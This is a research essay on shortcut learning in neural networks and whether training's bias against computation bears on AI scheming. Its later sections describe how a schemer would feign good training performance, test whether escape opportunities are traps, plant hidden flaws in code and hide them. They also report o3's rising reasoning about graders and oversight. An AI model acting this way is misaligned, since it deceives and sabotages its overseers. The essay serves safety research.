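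The effects of pretraining and counterexamples can also combine. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict a feature's influence on a model: how easy it is to extract after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contains. If pretraining makes the intended feature easier to extract, the model should therefore need fewer counterexamples. Tu and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned BERT-base on other sentence-pair datasets alongside the Quora questions. Its accuracy on PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, but fell to 38.2% when they removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data. Removing the same number of random Quora pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The additional datasets helped mainly by making those few counterexamples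 more useful.

Pretraining can also pass on shortcuts of its own. *LEVI* (2024) explains why fine-tuning may not remove them, using a linear model in which

change in a feature's weight = −learning rate × error × value of the feature.

If a misleading feature has a value of 0 in every fine-tuning example, its weight never changes, so the model still responds to the feature when it appears again after training. Fine-tuning on data that lacks the feature may therefore leave the shortcut intact. Counterexamples would produce errors that change the weight.

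### What the mechanisms predict

The mechanisms make different predictions when only one thing changes.

| Mechanism | Larger model, same data | More data from the same source | More varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from counterexamples | Less reliance, if there are counterexamples | Less reliance, as their number grows | Less reliance, if new sources add counterexamples |
| Less forgetting | Less reliance, once the model has room for the rare pattern | Little change if the model is too small | Less reliance, if the rare pattern becomes more common |
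| Mixing sources | No change | No change | Less reliance, if the sources disagree about the cue |
| Pretraining on the intended feature | No change | Less reliance, if the model needs more data to learn or prefer the feature | Less reliance, if the new data teach the feature |

The HEUR experiments come closest to changing only size. Their results fit both explanations that involve size, but they don't show which matters more. The strict capacity argument, that a model that is too small never learns the rare pattern, doesn't seem to describe BERT-base. On the lexical-overlap part of HANS, BERT-base averaged 53% after six passes over the training data in Bandel and colleagues' experiments, but 76% in Tu and colleagues' experiments, which used up to 20 passes. The training settings differed in other ways too, but BERT-base evidently had enough capacity to learn a better rule and needed more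 time to do so.

In question answering, *Think Twice* (2023) found that models with more parameters and more pretraining data generally relied less on biased features, though there were exceptions, such as RoBERTa-large on one bias. Because both factors varied, these comparisons can't separate their effects. Models trained directly on other question-answering datasets, which researchers often use to test robustness, were still more biased than people, so varied sources can share a shortcut.

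Under all of these mechanisms, a shortcut can persist when nothing in the training data contradicts it. This fits the finding that larger versions of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL were hardly better than smaller ones at counting the legs of altered animals.

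## Is a preference for shortcuts a preference for cheap computation?

One explanation for shortcuts is that training favours rules that need little computation. Recognising a texture seems easier than recognising a whole outline, and matching words seems easier than working out a sentence's grammar. But a cue can be easier in several ways, and a bias towards any of them could lead to the same shortcut.

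### Four properties of an attractive cue

- **Predictivity:** how often the cue gives the right label in the training data.
- **Availability:** how readily a network picks the cue up from the input during training. A background that fills most of a picture is more available than a small bird.
- **Description length:** how many bits it takes to write down the rule that uses the cue.
- **Computational cost:** how many steps it takes to apply the rule to one input.

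A rule can be short but slow. "Find the billionth prime number" is a brief instruction that takes a lot of work, while a printed table of primes is enormous but quick to consult. Some theories combine length and speed. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes a measure associated with Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior", which favours programs with a low value of

length in bits + log(running time).

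With base-2 logarithms, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 30, and a 28-bit program that runs for 2 steps scores 29. The longer program has the better (lower) score because it is much faster.

Computation can also be measured in more than one way. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) lists the average or maximum number of steps, the number of gates in a circuit, and the circuit's depth, which is its longest chain of operations from input to output. A large lookup table can have low depth but still need a huge number of gates.

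For texture and word overlap, the four properties usually coincide.

| Property | Texture | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Predictivity | High on ImageNet | High on MNLI |
| Availability | Repeats across the object | Visible in the words themselves |
| Description length | No need to describe how parts fit together | A one-line rule |
| Computational cost | Small patches are enough | No need to parse the sentence |

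A network's use of texture or overlap therefore doesn't reveal which property training favoured.

### Evidence for a bias towards low cost

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced the BagNets that Doshi and colleagues later used as a check. A BagNet scores each small patch of an image for every class and averages the scores, so the arrangement of the patches has no effect. With patches 33 pixels wide, the right class was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

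Small patches are much less useful without texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested networks on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every picture has the style of a random painting. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 10.0% by the same top-five measure, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of an image, scored 79.0% on the stylized pictures. *Shape or Texture* (2021) also found that deeper networks had more neurons that encode shape and fewer that encode texture, so using shape does seem to take more layers.

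A rule that uses less of the image doesn't always take less computation. BagNets use less of the image than ResNet-50 does, but they processed only about 155 images per second, compared with about 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the image less as it passes through the layers.

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence for a bias toward features that take less computation. They measured prediction depth, the layer after which a simple classifier applied to the network's internal features no longer changes its answer. They then stacked pairs of small pictures, with the shortcut on top and the intended cue below. Both pictures predicted the label perfectly in training. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top picture. The table gives average prediction depths in brackets.

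| Intended cue | Shortcut | Accuracy without the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (3.9) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 98.95 |
| Clothing (3.9) | Digits (2.2) | 50.75 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 98.30 |
| Japanese characters (5.0) | Digits (2.2) | 50.48 |
| Digits (2.2) | Planes and cars (6.8) | 99.5 |
| Digits (2.2) | Characters with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78 |

The network ignored the shortcut when the shortcut needed more layers than the intended cue. It usually relied on the shortcut when the shortcut needed fewer, though this result varied widely between runs. Both cues were always right, so a difference in how well they predicted the label can't explain the pattern. But Murali and colleagues also argue that networks learn cues with a low prediction depth, meaning those that need few layers, earlier in training. The experiment therefore doesn't separate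 the effect of how many layers a cue needs from the effect of how quickly the network learns it.

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that SGD generally favours shallow solutions. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer at which one can classify the training examples by finding the nearest class average. Once a network was deep enough for its task, adding layers barely changed its effective depth. They caution that SGD doesn't necessarily find the shallowest solution.

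A low effective depth also saves no computation in an ordinary network, which runs all its layers on every input. ResNet-50 does the same amount of arithmetic whether it classifies images by texture or by shape, so training can't reward it for finishing sooner. A bias toward less computation would have to work through the network's limited capacity, by favouring rules that use fewer layers or neurons. Coding agents, by contrast, can stop early, and they hacked more on harder tasks, though those tasks also lowered their chance of succeeding without hacking.

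### Learning fast and running fast

A network can learn a cue quickly even if the cue takes as long to compute as any other. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse why a network learns a simple shortcut first. Each input in their model is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The right label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number helps predict the label without the other. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a small share of examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

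They prove that a two-layer network trained by SGD learns in two main phases:

1. **The shortcut gets a head start.** The network's weights on both cues grow by a similar proportion at each step, but the shortcut also gets an added boost that is larger by a factor of roughly √d. With 10,000 numbers per input, that is about a hundredfold.
2. **The shortcut holds back XOR.** Once the network is confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, they produce very little error. The updates that would teach it XOR become exponentially smaller.

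As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the counterexamples. This happens even when the training data would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem assumes that the share of counterexamples, λ, shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. In simulations with a large enough fixed share, some neurons eventually learned XOR. For one idealised neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive

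growth rate of the XOR weight = 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ) / λ).

The rate is about 0.09 with 1% counterexamples and 0.40 with 10%. The simulated networks kept the shortcut even after learning XOR, as *Complexity Matters* (2024) had found in experiments.

In the theorem, the network relies on the shortcut because SGD can improve it sooner than XOR. The shortcut is also simpler than XOR, but the theorem doesn't support a bias toward functions that take less computation, because the network does the same arithmetic throughout training and the proof doesn't involve running time.

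The neural tangent kernel gives a more general account of learning speed. For any two examples, it measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Pictures with water in the background tend to affect one another strongly, so a step on one moves the answers for many. One can split the kernel into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of answers across the dataset that training adjusts independently. Each has an eigenvalue that sets its speed. For a very wide network trained on squared error,

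remaining error in a pattern = starting error × e^(−learning rate × eigenvalue × time).

Suppose one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another. When the first has only 1% of its error left, the second still has 63%.

Lim and colleagues show that when most training examples share a shortcut, the shortcut corresponds to the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. They also studied what happens after training has finished. In a simple case where each cue marks a separate group of examples, a linear network gives a cue the weight

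weight = p × m / (v + p × m²),

where p is the group's share of the data, m is the strength of the cue and v is the variation within groups. If m and v are both 1, a cue shared by 45% of examples gets a weight of 0.31, and a cue shared by 5% gets 0.05. If v is almost zero, both weights are close to 1. Variation among the examples therefore lets the common cue keep its advantage.

The proofs cover linear networks, and the result about learning speed also assumes infinite width, although ResNet-18 behaved similarly in experiments. A linear network favours the shortcut even though the shortcut takes no less computation than the intended feature. The network computes every feature in the same way, by multiplying the inputs by weights and adding the results.

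*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* reports experiments that support the same conclusion. The paper's simplest datasets mix two features into a list of 100 numbers, with one feature multiplied by a constant to make it larger. The multiplication doesn't change how well the feature predicts the label or how many steps it takes to read. Nonlinear networks still relied too heavily on the larger feature. With a 64-fold difference in size, they did so even when the larger feature was right 85% of the time and the smaller one 90%.

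### Where description length fits in

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suggest that networks behave as if they were choosing the rule with the lowest value of

total length = length of the rule + number of examples × extra bits per example.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus 0.3 bits per example to correct its imperfect predictions, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut's total is smaller only when there are fewer than 4,500 examples.

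A test of this theory used images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. Colour was a simple but unreliable cue. With more training images, networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape, close to the point the theory predicted. Across all the settings tested, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

More data did not always help. In another version, the last column of pixels in each image contained a watermark, chosen from a set of random patterns. The watermarks were highly predictive, but a network had to memorise many of them to use them. Networks relied on the digit's shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, but switched to the watermarks when trained on more. A larger training set can therefore lead networks to learn a more complicated shortcut.

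These results don't fully separate description length from learning speed, because Marty and colleagues estimate a rule's length from the error a network makes before it has seen enough examples to learn the rule. A rule that needs few examples therefore counts as short.

### Changing the preference without changing the cost

Training settings can change a network's reliance on a shortcut while the cost of each rule stays the same. Two important settings are the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each step. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that SGD with a small but finite learning rate behaves approximately as if it were minimising

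ordinary loss + penalty on large batch gradients.

A batch gradient is the change in parameters that would most quickly reduce the error on that batch. For small batches, the penalty's strength is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, found that larger learning rates and smaller batches reduced reliance on shortcuts. Using the whole dataset for every step did not reduce reliance and could increase it. This is likely because a network using a shortcut makes large errors on counterexamples, so batches that contain them have large gradients, which SGD's implicit regularization discourages.

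In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit from large learning rates across many datasets and architectures. They too point to confident mistakes on counterexamples as an important part of the mechanism. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) offers a different explanation, using the example of an accidental link between dogs and snow. If only a few photographs show huskies in snow, most batches contain none, and large steps on those batches can undo the link. This explanation could hold for a rare cue, but not for a shortcut that appears in most of the training data.

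Changing the training data can reverse a model's preference. Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that fine-tuning such a network on ordinary ImageNet returned it to a texture bias of 79.7%. Longer training can also change the preference, as it did for RoBERTa-base on MNLI.

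The amount of computation a rule needs can't explain these changes on its own. It could still matter if, among the rules that fit the data well, training favours the one that needs the least computation. The return to texture on ordinary ImageNet would fit this weaker explanation, but it would also fit a bias towards whatever the network learns fastest.

### Testing for a cost bias

Suppose networks rely on shortcuts only because limited capacity favors rules that need less computation. Larger networks trained on the same data should then rely on shortcuts less, because they have more room for rules that need more computation. More varied data should make no difference if network size stays fixed, because it changes neither the computation each rule needs nor the room available. The table applies these predictions to some of the earlier results.

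| Comparison | Result | Fits a pure cost bias? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger supervised ViTs, same data | Shape bias rises from 35% to 57% | Yes |
| BERT-large instead of BERT-base, one pass | HEUR on HANS falls from 93.7 to 63.5 | Yes |
| ELECTRA-large instead of ELECTRA-base, one pass | HEUR on paraphrases rises from 71.8 to 74.5 | No |
| Larger Tülu 3, same fine-tuning data | No clear trend | No |
| Deeper networks, same artificial data | Shortcut bias rises | No |
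| ResNet-50 trained on several JANuS sources instead of ImageNet | Accuracy on changed images rises from 50.5% to 65.5% | No |

The JANuS result contradicts the prediction about varied data. So do the findings that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the source of its images and that the developmental visual diet greatly raised shape bias in a network of fixed size. The prediction about size holds only in some cases, and larger models' better use of counterexamples could also explain those cases.

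Tu and colleagues' experiments favour the explanation based on counterexamples. If larger models did better only because they could compute rules that need more computation, they should keep much of their advantage when the counterexamples are removed. But without them, even the larger models did little or no better than chance on HANS. Small models could also compute these rules, since both BERT-base and ResNet-50 learned them from suitable training data.

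The weaker view is harder to test, because varied data can make a shortcut too inaccurate to use even if training favours rules that need little computation. A better test would use a cue that needs little computation but is slow to learn. The watermarks are close to such a cue, because they fill only one column of pixels, yet networks used the digit's shape first and needed more data to learn the watermarks. This suggests that ease of learning mattered more than the amount of computation. However, Marty and colleagues didn't measure how many layers or neurons each rule used, and recognising many random patterns may take a lot of neurons.

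None of the comparisons in the table measured how much computation the models used for the shortcut or for the intended rule. The closest measurements come from research on how many of their layers language models use. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) examined Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters to find the point where layers stop building new features and start refining existing ones. On school mathematics problems, this point came after about 75% of the layers in the 7-billion-parameter chat model and 73% in the 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller model has 28 layers and the larger has 64, so the larger model used more layers but about the same share of them. The models did not use noticeably more layers on harder problems.

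Two other studies of depth had mixed results, and neither tested for shortcuts. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that deeper models spread the same kind of computation over more layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that some fine-tuned models reached plausible answers in earlier layers on easier tasks, depending on how they were trained. To test directly whether models prefer shortcuts because these require less computation, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same sentence pairs, then compare the prediction depth of answers that follow word overlap with that of answers that use grammar.

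## What does the trend imply for the argument that scheming costs too much computation?

A schemer has to do the same work as a well-behaved model and also plan for power. If training favours models that need less computation, it might therefore select against schemers. Reliance on shortcuts can look like evidence of such a preference, because texture and word overlap seem to take little computation. If larger models rely on shortcuts less, the preference might be weakening, which would leave less protection against schemers. Whether any of this follows depends on how much computation scheming takes and on why reliance on shortcuts declines.

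### The extra reasoning a schemer needs

The extra computation that a schemer spends on strategy is its speed cost. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith attributes it to three kinds of reasoning:

- **Deciding to perform well:** the model has to work out that its long-term goal gives it a reason to score well in training, for example because a high score keeps training from changing the goal.
- **Checking for opportunities:** it has to judge whether it could now escape or seize power, and whether an apparent opening is a trap.
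- **Early undermining:** it may also sabotage its developers' work while they still control it, for instance by putting hidden flaws in code, and then has to conceal this.

Carlsmith thinks deciding is probably easy. Checking could take much more work under close monitoring. A model that checks too much neglects its task, but waiting too long gives people time to improve their safeguards.

Undermining is even harder than pretending to be loyal. Unlike a saboteur, a spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act like any other employee. A schemer can likewise avoid sabotage and behave exactly like a model that only wants a high score until a clear opportunity arrives. That reduces the extra computation it needs, but also makes it less dangerous in the meantime.

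The extra computation that scheming requires could matter in two ways. A schemer might earn slightly less reward because the computation it uses for strategy is not available for the task. Or SGD might favour models that compute less even when their rewards are equal. A comment exchange under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* illustrates the difference. A length penalty, which lowers a model's score for writing more, works through reward. A network's depth limits how many consecutive steps it can compute in one pass, regardless of reward, and SGD might also be biased towards shorter chains of steps.

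Shortcuts in classifiers bear mainly on the second possibility, since an ordinary classifier earns nothing extra for using a rule that finishes early.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Scheming might also have an advantage that offsets the extra computation it requires. Many different long-term goals would motivate scheming, so training could produce one that takes few parameters to represent. Carlsmith compares the two effects with a rough calculation.

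Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs fewer than 10,000 consecutive steps on each input. Deciding to perform well takes at least ten steps, and the network starts on its task only afterwards. Then

speed cost = 10 / 10,000 = 0.1% of the computation.

For the parameters, *Scheming AIs* assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as "honesty" and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. That leaves about a million parameters per concept. A schemer whose goal needed almost none would save

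1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.0001% of the parameters.

As a share of the total, the extra computation that scheming requires is a thousand times larger than a 0.0001% saving in parameters. The saving is probably even smaller, because a schemer must understand honesty to fake it. It could leave out only the parameters that turn the concept of honesty into a goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or 0.000000005% of a trillion-parameter model.

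This calculation compares a share of computation with a share of parameters, and nobody knows how much each matters in training. The extra computation outweighs the saved parameters only if 1% of computation matters more than a thousandth as much as 1% of parameters. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange if it didn't, but calls the calculation hazy and invites others to improve it. The result also depends on the assumed number of layers. GPT-4 reportedly has about 120, and with the same number of steps per layer, ten steps would be about 0.8% of its computation.

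Carlsmith also points out that a network may be able to plan in parallel with its task. The planning would then not delay the task, although it would still use some of the network's capacity.

A schemer could need even less extra computation if it stored the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. But storing the conclusion uses parameters or other memory, which reduces the advantage of having a simpler goal. SGD might also keep the stored conclusion and remove the long-term goal that led to it, so the model would no longer be a schemer. The result of checking for opportunities is harder to store because it changes with the situation.

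### Slack

Even if the extra computation needed for scheming lowers a model's performance, training won't correct the loss if it is too small. Slack is how far a model can fall short of the best possible training performance before training corrects it. Suppose similar training runs produce models that solve between 89% and 91% of their tasks. If scheming lowered a model's success rate from 90% to 89.9%, the loss would be much smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

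Carlsmith accepts that the extra computation that scheming requires could be too small to matter next to choices such as when to stop training or how much written reasoning to allow a model. The saving in parameters could also be too small to matter. If a model has a lot of slack in both computation and parameters, neither effect helps much in predicting whether training produces a schemer.

### Models that write out their reasoning

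The estimate assumes that a model answers after one pass through its network. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first, and each token takes another pass. If it writes 10,000 tokens at 10,000 steps each, it takes 100 million steps in total. The extra computation that scheming requires then depends heavily on how the model plans.

| Extra reasoning | Extra cost | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
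| Deciding once, within a single pass | 10 steps | 0.00001% |
| Deciding again for every token | 100,000 steps | 0.1% |
| Writing a short note about strategy | 20 tokens | 0.2% |
| Writing out a check for traps | 500 tokens | 5% |

Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% extra computation holds only if the model repeats its decision for every token. If it decides once and later passes can use the result, the extra computation falls to a tenth of the 0.0001% saving in parameters, which reverses the original comparison. Proportionally, it would still be about 2,000 times the saving under the smaller estimate of 50 parameters. A long written check would take 50 times as much computation as the original estimate.

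*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) argues that powerful scheming probably needs more consecutive steps than current models can perform in one pass, so some of the planning would have to appear in the text. It nevertheless predicts that the extra computation that scheming requires will matter little for models such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, because their training leaves so much room for it.

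DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, a method in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. If every answer starts with the same 20-token note about strategy, each uses the same extra computation, so comparing the answers creates no pressure to remove the note. Even if some answers omitted it, a 20-token difference would be hard to detect among answers that vary in length by thousands of tokens.

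The post suggests testing this by starting with a model that already schemes in a short passage at the beginning of its reasoning. It forecasts a 75% chance that about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero received would fail to remove the scheming, even with a mild length penalty.

### Making computation more expensive on purpose

If ordinary training has too weak a bias towards speed to discourage scheming, developers could strengthen it. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in readable text, and setting more sophisticated traps. Better traps make it harder for a model to check whether an opportunity to misbehave is real, so scheming requires more computation without adding much to what ordinary work requires.

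A penalty on average token use works better against scheming than a cap on the maximum. Suppose a hard task needs 1,000 tokens and an easy one needs 100. A cap of 1,000 tokens per task leaves a schemer 900 spare tokens on every easy task, whereas a small penalty for each token discourages planning on all of them. Such a preference for less computation is called a speed prior.

The main objection is that these measures could make models less competitive. Some come close to using less capable models, which would also reduce the risk of scheming, but developers have strong incentives to avoid doing that. *Scheming AIs* describes a related worry from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Larger models have more computation available, so they can use simple algorithms that take longer to run. Continued growth in model size may therefore push training towards simplicity and away from speed.

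Hubinger also notes that one way to favour speed, choosing the smallest model that fits the data, can give poor results on new data. As models grow, their error on new data can rise around the size at which they are just large enough to fit the training set exactly, then fall again. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, responds that current language models don't fit their training data exactly, so this result may not apply to them.

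Penalizing computation could also make models rely on shortcuts again. The largest LLaMA2 model, for example, relied much less on word overlap when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A penalty strong enough to stop a model from planning against its developers might also stop it from working out the right answer.

### Do shortcuts in classifiers rule out schemers?

One optimistic argument is that small classifiers learn shortcuts that take little computation, so training must favor low computation, and the same bias should eliminate schemers among frontier models.

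The evidence that networks prefer rules that need less computation is weak. They may instead favour whatever they learn fastest, and more varied training data reduced reliance on shortcuts without reducing the computation any rule needs.

Even if training favours rules that need less computation, the preference might be far too weak to rule out schemers. A shortcut replaces the intended computation, so a network that classifies images by texture may avoid most of the computation needed to recognise an outline. Scheming is added to the intended computation, so a schemer that writes a program still has to solve the programming problem, and dropping the scheming might save 0.1% of the computation. Training could favour large savings and still be insensitive to one this small.

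Favouring speed also does not necessarily favour good motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that speed may favour models that directly seek reward over schemers, because schemers must also reason about why reward serves a long-term goal. But speed may favour a patchwork of narrow habits over both, since habits are faster still. A schemer could use fast habits for most of its work and plan only occasionally.

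The most important difference between shortcuts and scheming is the training signal. A classifier that follows a shortcut makes mistakes on counterexamples, and the resulting loss pushes SGD to change it. A schemer that gives the same answers as a well-behaved model has the same loss as that model on every training example. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that, in general, identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different behaviour in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

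Ordinary data, however varied, don't separate a careful schemer from a well-behaved model the way a photograph of a cow on a beach separates "cow" from "grass". The nearest thing to such a counterexample for scheming is a trap, a situation in which the model could apparently misbehave without getting caught. A careless schemer would misbehave there, and training could then correct it, but a careful one would recognise the trap or wait for a better opportunity.

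### Do weaker shortcuts make schemers more likely?

Larger models often rely less on shortcuts. The opposing, pessimistic argument is that training's bias toward solutions that need little computation must therefore be weakening, so schemers should become more common.

Larger models relied less on shortcuts mainly because they learned more from counterexamples in the training data. When Tu and colleagues removed those counterexamples from MNLI, most of the gains on HANS disappeared. The improvement therefore doesn't imply that training penalized wasted computation any less in larger models.

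A weaker penalty also gives a model no reason to scheme. A schemer needs a long-term goal, an understanding of its training, and grounds to expect that performing well will bring it power later. Learning that "the doctor paid the actor" differs from "the actor paid the doctor" provides none of these. The effect of a speed penalty is easiest to see in terms of odds:

odds of a schemer = odds from all other causes × effect of the speed penalty.

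Suppose the other causes put the odds of scheming at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A penalty that halves the odds makes them 1 to 6, or about 14%. Removing this penalty would be a serious increase in the probability, but only back to 25%. If slack means that the penalty reduces the odds by only 1%, removing it would raise the probability from 24.8% to 25%.

The case for expecting schemers therefore has to come from the other causes. The main alternative in *Scheming AIs* is a counting argument. A very wide range of long-term goals would motivate scheming, while the goals that lead to good performance for other reasons are more specific. Carlsmith gives this some weight but warns that counting goals leaves out the power of selection. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step could halve the number of remaining candidates. A hundred extra steps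 would overcome the imbalance, and training a large model may take more than a million steps.

Scale could still make schemers more likely without changing how much models rely on shortcuts. Ten steps of planning take up a smaller share of a model's computation as the total grows. More capable models may also be better at escaping or at cooperating with other AIs, which would make scheming a more promising strategy.

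### What reasoning models add

R1-Zero has several things that a schemer would need: the ability to plan, extensive knowledge of AI training, and room to reason at length. Its developers also did not train its written reasoning to look harmless. Yet *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* reports no traces of scheming in that reasoning in ordinary training environments. If the extra computation that scheming requires is too small to explain this absence, there must be another explanation.

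The post mainly suggests that pretraining on human text makes human-like reasoning the default. A few megabytes of example reasoning are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, while the base model holds terabytes of parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore adds relatively little, and the model's reasoning stays close to the way people solve problems. In the pretraining text, people who try hard at mathematics are very rarely feigning that effort to gain power.

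The same parameters produce a model's short answers and its long reasoning, so a benign personality in one is likely to appear in the other unless training makes them differ. Most reinforcement learning also doesn't teach a model its goals. R1 was probably already applying full effort to mathematics after ten of its 10,000 training steps, and it spent the rest learning which methods work.

These considerations lower the post's estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15%. The estimate covers the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold, not vastly superhuman systems, and it accounts for the safeguards developers might use. The post acknowledges that the argument from pretraining depends on how developers build future models. If reinforcement learning contributed much more, human text might constrain a model's reasoning less.

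One commenter replied that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasons about reward explicitly and at length. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied this version in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI. They define metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model was given. During a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training, the share of answers on alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests.

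In one test, which tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming became more common while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. This counts against the idea that training removes strategic thought to save computation. But reasoning about the grader may earn a model enough reward to justify the computation, while planning for a distant takeover might not.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change what it does. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that graders prefer a certain style of code and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. They then calculated

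grader gap = share of answers in the style when the grader prefers it − share when the grader opposes it.

If the shares were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. The gap tended to rise across successive versions of o3 during its reinforcement learning, while preferences between the other authorities stayed near zero. In an experiment on honesty, the later version's behaviour also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means.

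*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes similar behaviour in a simpler setting. The model repeatedly considered nearly every plausible account of what would earn reward. It also used hints labelled "score" or "grade" more as training went on.

These results make it harder to argue that reasoning about reward takes too much computation, or is too inefficient, for training to produce it. They don't show that the models are schemers. A model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means to power may reason about the grader in the same way, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that covers both. But if a model already reasons this way, then to decide to perform well as a schemer, it only has to conclude that reward now will help its own goals later.

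The commenter and the post's author disagree about why that further thought seems to be missing. The commenter thinks current models lack lasting hidden goals because developers rarely train them on long tasks, which could change. The post's author thinks the models' reasoning about reward is too unsystematic to suggest scheming, and that many of the examples come from tests whose prompts steer them towards misbehaviour. The commenter answers that at least one of these tests gave the model no goal or role.

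Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Metagaming on the record-falsification test fell from 54.9% in the early version of o3 to 2.7% in the released one. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down.

### Can the trends be extrapolated?

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments both extend a pattern in small models to much larger ones. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often such patterns are regular enough to extrapolate. Using results on 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models, they compared performance on each task with pretraining loss, the model's error at predicting text. A regular trend would follow a straight line after a simple rescaling of the loss.

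Performance came close to such a line on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, it got worse as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

The shape of a trend could also depend on the experiment. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, changed direction in one study and improved smoothly in another. One study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, but a study with a wider range found a trend.

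The evidence on word overlap has the same weakness. The HEUR experiments mostly compared two sizes in each family, which is too few to show whether a trend changes direction or jumps suddenly, and the largest model had only about 355 million parameters. Larger models relied much less on overlap in natural language inference but hardly less in recognising paraphrases, which is another reason not to project a single trend to frontier models.

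The 39% figure describes ordinary performance in one collection of experiments, so it is not the probability that a trend in shortcut reliance will continue. Lourie and colleagues also note that better methods might make scaling more predictable. Extending a shortcut trend to scheming is a bigger leap than any they examined, because it changes both the size of the model and what is being predicted. Even a perfectly regular trend in HEUR scores would give us no information about a model's long-term goals.
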